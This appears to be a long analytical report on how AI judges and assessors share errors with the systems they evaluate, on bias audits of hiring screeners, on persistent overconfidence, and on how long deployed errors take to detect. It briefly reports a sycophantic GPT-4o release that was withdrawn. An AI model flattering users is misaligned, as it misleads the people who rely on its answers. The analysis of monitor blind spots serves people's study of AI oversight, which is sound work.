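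*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models that had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33 per cent of the time. In another set of 349 models, pairs matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

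Two models can be expected to make the same mistake more often than random choice would predict, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But whatever the reason for a shared mistake, a judge that made it will approve the answer. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, the marks overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge. The marks also underrated models more accurate than the judge, because the judge rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

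Their test on résumés has a weaker control. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with human ones. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. But if a human rating was too high, every model's rating would appear too low. If human and model ratings were equally noisy, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 between models whose own errors were unrelated.

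Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept all the questions but subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their similarity score is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would give the same answer about 65 per cent of the time. If they instead agree 80 per cent of the time, their similarity is about 0.4. The full measure uses the probability a model gives to each option, not only its final choice.

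Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The 39 models had also answered the questions as multiple choice, which gave a separate measure of their accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51 per cent to the Qwen model's 41. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found that models more similar to a judge tended to get higher marks from it, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges. They caution that this doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

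The models in these two studies are now old, but recent ones also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of answers with trusted labels for which was better. The judges were right 92 per cent of the time on average. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have at that accuracy if their errors were independent, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. In a larger group that also included three Gemini models, adjusting for question difficulty left the correlation almost unchanged.

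Wrong labels could explain part of this correlation. If 3 per cent of labels were wrong and the judges made independent errors on 5 per cent of pairs, their errors would appear to have a correlation of about 0.33, because the judges would usually all disagree with the same wrong labels. But on a second set of pairs, where the three judges matched the labels only 71 per cent of the time, the correlation was 0.60. A few wrong labels couldn't produce a correlation that high, though the judges may have applied different standards from the people who wrote the labels.

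Rao and Callison-Burch had a similar difficulty when they checked whether other judges repeated the errors that Jev had made most confidently. The other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent for independent errors. But most of the judges also gave lower marks than people did on six of the seven graded sets, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Some of the shared errors may therefore have occurred because the judges were stricter than the human raters.

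### Panels of judges

A firm could have several judges vote, but correlated errors limit how much this helps. By the formula used earlier for related forecasting questions, three judges with an error correlation of 0.56 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

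A panel of AI judges can still be useful when their errors are correlated. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026) were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed each individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding another family helped more than rewording the instructions. The estimated number of independent votes also depends on the method used. For the same 32 judges, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports about two by one method and between 4 and 6.5 by another.

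The most independent panel of models may not be the most accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok had only 1.4 effective votes but was right 93.3 per cent of the time.

### Self-preference

An AI judge may also favour its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. This comparison controls for the answer's quality. But a model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug may write that dose and then approve it because of the same error, even if it doesn't favour its own work.

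In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by replacing the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. On one set of open-ended requests, a small Llama judge gave its own answer a 39.1 per cent chance of being better when it was worse, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' bad answers. Across repeats of four earlier studies, the judges' difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The judges still approved many bad answers, but mostly not because the answers were their own.

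In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200. All ten models then scored the selections. The overall self-preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. But selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 out of 7, and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. A firm can avoid this effect by not telling the judge who produced the work.

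Xu and colleagues found a much larger effect when models compared their own writing with people's. They took 2,245 résumés from before AI writing tools were common and had models rewrite only the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own summary and the same candidate's original. After controls for features such as length, tone and word choice, the larger models favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 points. GPT-4o's bias was 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary 91 per cent of the time. Three models tended to choose their own summaries even when human readers had preferred the originals.

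This may be mostly a preference for AI writing in general. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than not, and when Xu and colleagues used human judgements to control for quality, none of the biases between models was statistically significant. In simulated hiring, candidates with a summary from the screening model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written ones. If a firm replaced its managers' progress reports with AI-written ones, an AI assessor might conclude that progress had improved when only the writing had changed.

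Telling GPT-4o to ignore who had written the summaries reduced its bias from 82 points to 61. Combining its votes with those of two very small models reduced the bias to 30. But adding judges that choose almost at random would also reduce measured bias, so a firm that tries this should check that the panel still rates good work above bad.

### Reading the file again or seeing what happened

Most of these judges read an answer or a document without seeing what happened when someone used it. Suppose a housing association uses a model to decide, from tenants' messages, which boiler repairs can wait until spring. A second model that reads the same messages can notice if the first one overlooked a smell of gas. But if both models treat a rattling noise as harmless when it is often an early sign of failure, the second will approve the first one's mistakes. A person without that bias might also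 approve them, because the messages don't show whether rattling boilers later fail.

An assessor that sees the repair log can find this error. Suppose the model gave each of 20 rattling boilers a 10 per cent chance of failing within a month, and 8 failed. If the model were right, the chance of 8 or more failures would be less than 1 in 2,000. The assessor could be a copy of the first model, since it only has to recognise from the log that a boiler failed. The resolver in the forecasting study by Turtel and colleagues had a similar task.

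In software, the equivalent is to run the code. Zhao and colleagues had a GPT-based judge choose between two sets of software tests by reading them. Adding a note about formatting and trivia, without changing the tests, lowered the judge's accuracy from 77.5 to 62.5 per cent. The note would not have changed the results of running the tests.

The same distinction applies to staff and public programmes. A model that rates a support call from its transcript alone can give a confident wrong answer a high rating. If it also has a record of whether the customer rang again, it has some evidence of whether the answer worked. Similarly, an AI evaluation of a job-training programme that relies on the programme's own reports can repeat their mistakes. Employment records for participants and for similar people who didn't take part could contradict those reports.

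Seeing the outcome doesn't remove every shared error. If the association replaced a boiler, the log can't show what would have happened had it kept the old one. When the outcome is a written complaint, both models may misread it in the same way, for example by taking "thanks for nothing" as thanks.

### The case for AI assessment

Many outcomes go unread because nobody has time to read them. Suppose a company receives 10,000 complaints a month and its staff can read 200. If 50 of the complaints are about the same AI error, a random sample of 200 will include one of them on average and has a 36 per cent chance of including none. A model could read all 10,000. If it caught 70 per cent of the 50 and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would pass on about 135 complaints, 35 of them about the error. The staff would then read fewer complaints and almost certainly notice the problem.

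Human assessors share errors too. Goel and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which recruiters favoured candidates whose knowledge and skills resembled their own. Rao and Callison-Burch had ratings from several people for six of their datasets. On four of these, the AI judges agreed with the average human rating more closely than a typical human rater agreed with the other raters. On essays by language learners, though, the human raters agreed with each other far more than the AI judges agreed with them.

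Judges also differ in their biases, which gives a firm some choice. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judges had a length bias and the fourth did not. A judge's overall rate of agreement with people may not reveal such differences, so a firm that cares about a particular bias has to test for it.

Adding a person doesn't guarantee an independent assessment either. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) points out that people who work alongside an AI system tend to adopt its biases, as participants did in the University of Washington's hiring study. Human assessors are more likely to be independent if they record their own verdict before seeing the AI's.

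### What would show that an assessor is independent enough

An AI assessor from a different company can still make the same errors as the system it assesses. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. They recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples.

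The decisions that the firm has people check should include some that the assessor approved. In the earlier example, a random 200 of these would contain about 2 errors if the assessor was independent and about 13 if it shared the blind spot. The people checking them need to know what happened afterwards, or at least to work out the right decision without seeing either model's answer. If they check only the decisions that the assessor flagged, they will never find the 60 errors it can't detect.

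A second test, based on the method of Roytburg and colleagues, compares how often the assessor catches the system's errors with how often it catches equally difficult errors made by people or unrelated models. If it catches 90 per cent of the others' errors but only 36 per cent of the system's, it probably shares the system's blind spots. If it catches about 36 per cent of both, it may simply be a poor assessor, and replacing it with a more accurate one could be enough.

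The firm can compare how often two assessors both miss a known error with how often they would if their errors were independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) gives a general formula for this gap. If each assessor misses 20 per cent of known errors, both would miss 4 per cent if their errors were independent. If both actually miss 15 per cent, the second assessor catches only a quarter of the errors the first one misses.

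The size of the trusted set determines which blind spots these tests can find. If an assessor catches 90 of 100 known errors, its true catch rate is probably between 84 and 96 per cent, which rules out a blind spot that accounts for 60 per cent of errors. But if a blind spot accounts for only 1 per cent of errors, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 will come from it. A firm that worries about a rare but serious error, such as overlooking a gas leak, would need to collect examples of it deliberately.

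## What changed and what persisted across model generations

If errors get corrected because outcomes are quick and clear, they should fall more from one model generation to the next on tasks a program can check than on other tasks.

The first half of that prediction holds up well. The best models' failure rate on the coding tasks of SWE-bench Pro fell from 76.7 to 19.7 per cent in eight months, although OpenAI's audit found many of the tasks faulty. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions, some in advanced mathematics, with known answers. Models tested at its release in early 2025 got more than 90 per cent wrong, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). By August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 44.5 per cent wrong on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

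The second half is more doubtful, and the best evidence against it comes from hiring.

### An audit of 14 models as hiring screeners

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 models screen fictitious applicants for 6,006 real entry-level jobs in the United States. For each job they made four pairs of applicants, or 24,024 pairs per model, with each pair matched on education, work history, age and gender. One applicant in each pair had a name that Americans associate with Black people and the other had one associated with White people. The model was given one applicant at a time and answered only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A second test compared men's and women's names in 48,048 pairs, for every model except Grok.

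In the table, a positive race gap means the model favoured White-coded names, and a positive gender gap means it favoured men. Both gaps are in percentage points. The last column, calculated from the audit's counts, is the share of Black–White pairs in which only one applicant got an interview.

| Model | Year | Said yes | Race gap | Gender gap | Pairs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
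| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 | 8.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
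| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | – | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

(The audit dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

The only model from 2023 turned down about 10 per cent of applicants with Black-coded names and 8 per cent of those with White-coded names. That gap was larger than the 1.6 points economists had measured in a field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-coded names. Nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, or seven after adjusting for the number of models tested. The gender results followed the same pattern, with ten of the twelve later models favouring women.

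The later models' race gaps average 0.8 points, ignoring direction. Most of these models are closer to equal treatment than GPT-3.5-turbo, but Llama-3.1-8B is further from it. The gaps for OpenAI's four models went from +2.12 to −0.61, then −0.16 and −0.14, which looks like a bias settling towards zero. There is no such trend across companies, and the newest model, GLM-5.1, has one of the larger gaps, so the overall change is too inconsistent to call a correction.

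Names still affect individual applicants. GPT-5.4-mini split 7.4 per cent of its pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but it favoured the White-coded name about as often as the Black-coded one. In the notation *e* = *b* + *ε*, the lean *b* has almost gone but the scatter *ε* remains. Some of that scatter may come from models giving slightly different answers to identical requests.

### How a paired audit works without an outcome

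Employers learned no more about rejected applicants in 2026 than in 2023, so the simple claim predicts that the gap should have persisted. A paired audit gets round the missing outcomes. Let *v* be the score an applicant deserves, and let *b*_W and *b*_B be what the screener wrongly adds for a White-coded or a Black-coded name. The difference between the two scores is

(*v* + *b*_W) − (*v* + *b*_B) = *b*_W − *b*_B

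The unknown *v* cancels out and leaves the bias. Nobody has to hire either applicant or decide how good they are.

The statistical test uses only pairs in which the two names got different decisions, because the other pairs carry no information about the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different decisions in 1,396 pairs. If names made no difference, White-coded names would have gotten the better decision in about 698 of these pairs, with a standard deviation of about 19, but they got it in 953.

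The audit is also quick and cheap. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, put the cost of screening with GPT-4o at about $10.50 per 1,000 applications. At that price, screening the 48,048 applications in the race test would cost about $500, so a developer could repeat the test on every new version before release. An audit of only 200 pairs would have had a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way, too wide to detect the 2.12-point gap for GPT-3.5-turbo.

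The method depends on people agreeing in advance that the changed feature shouldn't matter. If an auditor added a five-year career break to one résumé in each pair and the screener scored those résumés lower, the audit would show that the break lowered the scores. It wouldn't show whether the penalty was too large, because a long break might affect how well a person does the job. Determining that requires evidence of how people with career breaks perform.

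### How much weight the audit can bear

The evidence for pro-White bias before the reversal comes from one model. An earlier study by Veldanda and others (2023) found no detectable bias by race or gender in a few models of the time. Gao and colleagues reasonably object that the résumés in that study differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of a name. Even so, pro-White bias in 2023 models in general remains poorly documented.

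The set-up also differs from how many firms would use a model. The researchers switched off the GPT-5 models' step-by-step reasoning and allowed no explanation or score in the answers. Results may depend on these choices. GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13 per cent of applicants in the race test but 45 per cent in the gender test, although the researchers built both sets of applicants in much the same way.

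The audit also doesn't show what caused the change. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then back towards it. That fits OpenAI's four models, but the researchers tested only finished models and present no evidence about how developers trained them. The developers may have run audits like this one, or the gap may have reversed as a side effect of training models to avoid offence.

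### Biases that persisted or grew

Another comparison across generations points the other way. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, asked 12 models to invent "20 diverse user profiles" at a time, until they had 10,000 from each. They then measured how strongly names, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation went with the invented people's class, education, job and interests. Their measure starts from a standard one, Cramér's *V*:

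*V* = √[*χ*² / (*n* × min(*k* − 1, *r* − 1))]

Here *n* is the number of profiles, and *k* and *r* are the numbers of categories, such as genders and occupations. *χ*² measures how far the counts depart from what they would be if gender and occupation were unrelated. *V* ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible association. The researchers rescaled *V* so that anything above 1 exceeds the usual threshold for a large effect.

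The average fell from 0.803 for GPT-3.5 to 0.707 for GPT-4 and 0.678 for GPT-4o, then rose to 0.838 for GPT-4.1 and 0.950 for GPT-5. This suggests that GPT-4 and GPT-4o improved on GPT-3.5, but that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were worse than all three on this measure.

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Gao and colleagues measured which way a decision about someone went, while Cao and colleagues measured how strong a pattern was among invented people, regardless of its direction. On the second measure, a model scores as biased whether it makes lesbian characters engineers unusually often or unusually rarely, though only the rarity fits the usual stereotype. The share of lesbian characters working in IT rose from an average of 3.7 per cent in OpenAI's earlier models to 22 per cent in GPT-5. A stronger pattern may matter to a company that uses invented customers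 to plan its products, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 would treat real applicants worse.

Whether a model shows bias depends on how race or gender is signaled, as well as on how bias is measured. In a commentary, Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that training on human preferences has taught models to give unbiased answers when race or gender is obvious, while less obvious biases have persisted or grown. Their clearest example is a 2024 paired test that gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. Several models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs and were more likely to convict them or sentence them to death. The same models described African Americans positively when asked directly. Much of the commentary's evidence comes from older models, and one of its authors owns shares in a company that works on removing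 bias from machine learning.

Cognitive biases, the errors of judgement that psychologists first catalogued in people, have also changed unevenly. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), a study of stock-ordering decisions, describes the most direct test of the claim, in which other researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases. GPT-4 was more accurate on tasks with objective solutions but showed stronger human-like biases on tasks that depended on preferences, as the claim predicts. But both models date from 2023 or earlier, and some of these biases may not be errors. A review, *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2024), mentions risk aversion and a preference for certainty, and someone who takes a certain $50 over a gamble on $110 hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

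Larger surveys show that much bias remains. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), Knipper, Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases. According to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), two of those models that had been trained to reason, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were less affected by how a choice was worded (framing) but did no better on the other biases.

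Political lean is harder still to track. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues and found that the stance stayed the same across different ways of prompting in only 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs. Changing the language of the prompt had the largest effect. A researcher who finds a shift between two generations therefore has to rule out differences in the prompts before attributing it to the developer. There is also no agreed position for models to move towards. DeepSeek's model consistently supported the Chinese government where most others opposed it, and each developer could regard its own model as neutral.

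### Overconfidence where answers are easy to check

Overconfidence poses the opposite problem for the claim that faster feedback gets errors corrected. Anyone with an answer key can compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, so this bias should have shrunk along with the number of wrong answers.

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam state their confidence in each answer. At launch, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 80 points. By February 2026 it was 50 points for the top scorer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a copy of an encyclopedia article that reproduces Scale AI's figures. Most of that fall could have happened without models getting any better at estimating their own accuracy. A model that always reports 90 per cent confidence has a gap of 80 points when it gets 10 per cent of answers right, and 44 points when it gets 46 per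 cent right. The top scorer in August 2025 also had a gap of 50 points but got only 25 per cent right, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was probably more confident as well as more accurate.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident. Overconfidence shrank steadily as Claude models became more capable, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

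Each model then received a series of nine paid tasks, chosen so that it could do about half of them. It earned $1 for each success, lost $1 for each failure, and got immediate, unambiguous feedback on every task it accepted. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the tasks and made money, but it kept overestimating its chances. Despite this feedback, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above one half by the ninth task.

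More recent models are better on average, but not uniformly. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some with answers that were practically impossible to know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about level with a person who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score they could have got by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was newer than several of the other models.

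Developers may have been causing this overconfidence while they corrected other biases. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites research by Xie and others which suggests that models trained to imitate example answers tend to be well calibrated, and that training on rewards makes them overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that the chat format is another source of overconfidence. Models were up to 26 per cent more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

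A unit test shows whether code works, but a developer who rewards a model only for passing has no reason to expect its stated confidence to be accurate. The developer could also use the test result to train confidence, by scoring the model's estimate of how likely its code was to pass, as researchers already do with forecasts. Fast, clear feedback on overconfidence was therefore available all along, but the usual reward didn't include it.

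### Whether a fairer screener picks better workers

A screener that approved every applicant would pass any name-swap audit. In the Gao audit, models given the same applicants and jobs offered interviews to between 13 and 91 per cent of applicants. At least some of those models must have been far too strict or far too lenient, and the audit can't show which.

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested the competence of the free versions of eight AI services. He removed the names from three résumés and had each model rate them for the right job and for two unrelated ones. For a human resources post, ChatGPT's standard model gave the matching résumé 83 out of 100 and the other two 61 and 24. Grok's gave 92, 92 and 89. Whether the résumé matched the job explained 79 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT's ratings and none of the variation in Grok's. Yet Grok had looked fair on two of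 the three résumés in Webster's bias test, giving every name the same average score as the version with no name. Webster calls this appearance of fairness in a model that can't judge résumés the "Illusion of Neutrality". He used only three résumés, and the ranking of these mid-2025 models is probably out of date, but a bias audit can still pass a model that can't tell which résumé suits the job.

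Anzenberg and colleagues used about 10,000 real job applications, with names removed, to check whether models gave higher scores to people who had gone on to get an interview, an offer or a job. Given one successful and one unsuccessful applicant chosen at random, GPT-4o ranks the successful one higher 76 per cent of the time, and its successor GPT-4.1 does so 77 per cent of the time. Llama rose from 74 to 76 per cent between versions, and OpenAI's small reasoning models stayed at 76. Coding scores rose far more over a similar period, which fits the claim that models improve more slowly where outcome feedback is slow. However, past recruiters' decisions may be too inconsistent for any model to predict much better.

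Racial gaps remained even without names, and they didn't consistently shrink or grow. The researchers divided the selection rate of the lowest-scoring racial group by the rate of the highest-scoring group. This ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.72 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and rose from 0.64 to 0.79 between o3-mini and o4-mini. Unlike a gap between paired applicants, a gap between real groups may partly reflect differences in experience, so it isn't proof of error.

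The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and their own model scored best, at 85 per cent with a ratio of 0.96. But success here means that a recruiter liked the applicant. Neither figure measures job performance, and the applicants recruiters rejected never had the chance to show how well they could do the job.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The speed of feedback explains the progress in coding and mathematics, but not why the name gap reversed or why overconfidence survived. Publicity might explain those outcomes. Discrimination by name has been well known since 2004, when Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that résumés with White-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks from employers. In 2018 the press reported that an experimental Amazon tool had marked down résumés containing the word "women's". A developer would expect journalists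 to try the same tests on a chatbot. Public complaint also helps explain why OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. Bias involving dialect and career breaks has had much less coverage.

Law is another possible explanation, though the timing supports it better than the size of the gaps does. New York City began requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools in July 2023, after GPT-3.5-turbo and before every other model in the Gao audit. But US regulators use a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate shouldn't fall below four-fifths of another's, and GPT-3.5-turbo would have passed with a ratio of about 0.98. The only gap in the audit that would have failed is Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women, at about 0.79. A smaller gap can still be illegal, but a developer worried about discrimination law would presumably have aimed for no gap, and several later models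 have gaps in the opposite direction.

Commercial value matters for code because customers notice when it doesn't run. Webster cites a survey in which more than 100 people in the industry often treated fairness as less important than accuracy or security. On that evidence, developers would have put more work into coding errors than into hiring bias even if feedback on both had been equally quick. Commercial value is a weaker explanation for overconfidence, which loses money for anyone who relies on an agent to choose its own tasks. Customers may find it harder to compare models on overconfidence because most published rankings show only how often a model is right.

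The attention of researchers and developers may also affect which biases get corrected. Cao and colleagues cite a count of 4,140 papers on bias and stereotypes in language technology, of which 54.1 per cent concerned gender and 25.8 per cent race, with little on sexual orientation. If we average their own results by category, the association rose between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 by 0.04 for gender, 0.15 for ethnicity and 0.16 for sexual orientation. This order fits the idea that attention helps, but the increases for ethnicity and sexual orientation are practically equal, and even gender bias, the most studied, didn't shrink.

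These explanations overlap, since publicity and law both give a developer a reason to run a test that was available anyway. A better way to separate them would be to run the same paired audit on old and new models, testing several applicant features. Race is legally protected and widely publicised, age is protected but gets less publicity, and taste in sport is neither. If the gaps had shrunk for race and age but not for sport, law would be a more likely cause than the existence of a quick test. This audit would require the old models, which Marin-Llobet and colleagues have asked developers to keep available.

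## Whether an error is detected before it spreads

A paired audit can expose some errors before a model's release, but others show up only in use. By then the system may already be making thousands of decisions a day. Detection latency, the time from an error's first deployment until someone can show that it exists, is roughly

*T* = *L* + *n*/(*r* × *c*)

Here *L* is the wait for a single outcome, *n* is the number of outcomes needed, *r* is the number of decisions per day or year, and *c* is the share of those decisions whose outcomes someone sees. *n* and *c* had other meanings in the earlier formula for the time to correction. That formula assumed that one noticed error could be enough to prompt a correction, but showing that a system errs in the same direction across many cases usually takes many more outcomes.

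### Two hours or twenty years

Suppose a new model raises the failure rate from 10 to 12 per cent. To detect this, someone has to compare cases from the new model with cases handled some other way. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ≈ 3,840

cases, with the same 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 80 per cent chance of detection as before. The formula squares the difference between the two rates, so small errors are expensive to find. A rise from 10 to 11 per cent takes about 14,750 cases in each group, while a rise from 10 to 20 per cent takes only about 200.

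In the table, a developer runs 100,000 automated tests a day, half on the old version of a coding model and half on the new one. An employer hires 200 people a year on a screener's advice and 200 on its recruiters' advice, and counts a hire as a failure if the person leaves within a year.

| | Cases a group | Time to collect 3,840 | Wait for an outcome | Detection latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 50,000 a day | 2 hours | Seconds | 2 hours |
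| One employer | 200 a year | 19 years | 1 year | 20 years |
| 100 employers together | 20,000 a year | 10 weeks | 1 year | 14 months |

Pooling removes nearly all of the 19 years but doesn't shorten the one-year wait. It assumes that the 100 employers record failures the same way and that the screener makes roughly the same error for all of them. For applicants the screener rejected, *c* is zero, so pooling doesn't help, however many employers take part.

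### How much harm accumulates first

If the rate of decisions is constant, the number that the system makes before anyone can show the error is

*r* × *T* = *r* × *L* + *n*/*c*

The second term doesn't depend on *r*. When outcomes arrive immediately, faster adoption leads to earlier detection, but the system still makes the same number of decisions before then. The first term does grow with *r*, because every new user adds decisions that nobody can judge yet. In the pooled example, detecting the error requires outcomes for 3,840 people, and the screener picks another 20,000 during the year's wait. At two extra failures per 100 hires, that makes about 480 extra failures. If the same 100 employers didn't share their records, the screener would pick about 404,000 people before a typical employer could detect the error, including about 8,000 extra failures.

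Adoption usually grows, and repair also takes time. Suppose a screener wrongly rejects 2 per cent of applicants and initially handles 10,000 applications a month.

| Time from release to repair | Wrong rejections, constant use | Wrong rejections, use doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,200 | 2,600 |
| 12 months | 2,400 | 13,000 |

Repairing the screener in half the time halves the harm if use is constant, and cuts it by 80 per cent if use doubles every three months.

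There are few good figures on how fast hiring tools have spread. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), relying on court filings cited by Reuters, reports that more than 80 per cent of US employers use AI to recruit or screen applicants "in some capacity". That figure doesn't show how quickly use grew, and it probably overstates how many applicants an AI system actually scores. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday, in a lawsuit over its hiring software, counted 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed AI features and nearly 500 that hadn't. An error introduced by an update to a system already in use, however, can spread without any new customers adopting the system.

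### Losing the comparison group

More users mean more cases, but fewer that the model hasn't influenced. The times below are for the same 100 employers, which together make 40,000 hires a year, with different shares of those hires picked by the screener. They leave out the one-year wait.

| Share picked by the screener | Time to collect enough cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 weeks |
| 50% | 10 weeks |
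| 90% | 26 weeks |
| 99% | 4½ years |
| 100% | Never |

When the screener handles 10 per cent of hiring, it has produced too few hires to compare with others, and at 99 per cent there are too few others. At 100 per cent, its hires can only be compared with people hired before it was introduced, and a recession could distort that comparison. A staged release delays reaching 100 per cent.

A paired audit needs neither untouched employers nor outcomes, so *L* is close to zero. A model answering one applicant per second would take about 13 hours to produce the 48,048 answers in the race test by Gao and colleagues. But their paper appeared in June 2026, three years after the release of GPT-3.5-turbo, the model that favoured White-coded names. The formula gives only the earliest date at which someone could show an error, because somebody still has to run the test.

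### The Epic sepsis model

OpenAI spotted the sycophancy in GPT-4o within days, but errors in a medical warning system are harder to see, even though the outcomes are known quickly. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is usually clear within days whether the patient has sepsis, and the evidence goes into the same records.

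Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the first version on hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and found that it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

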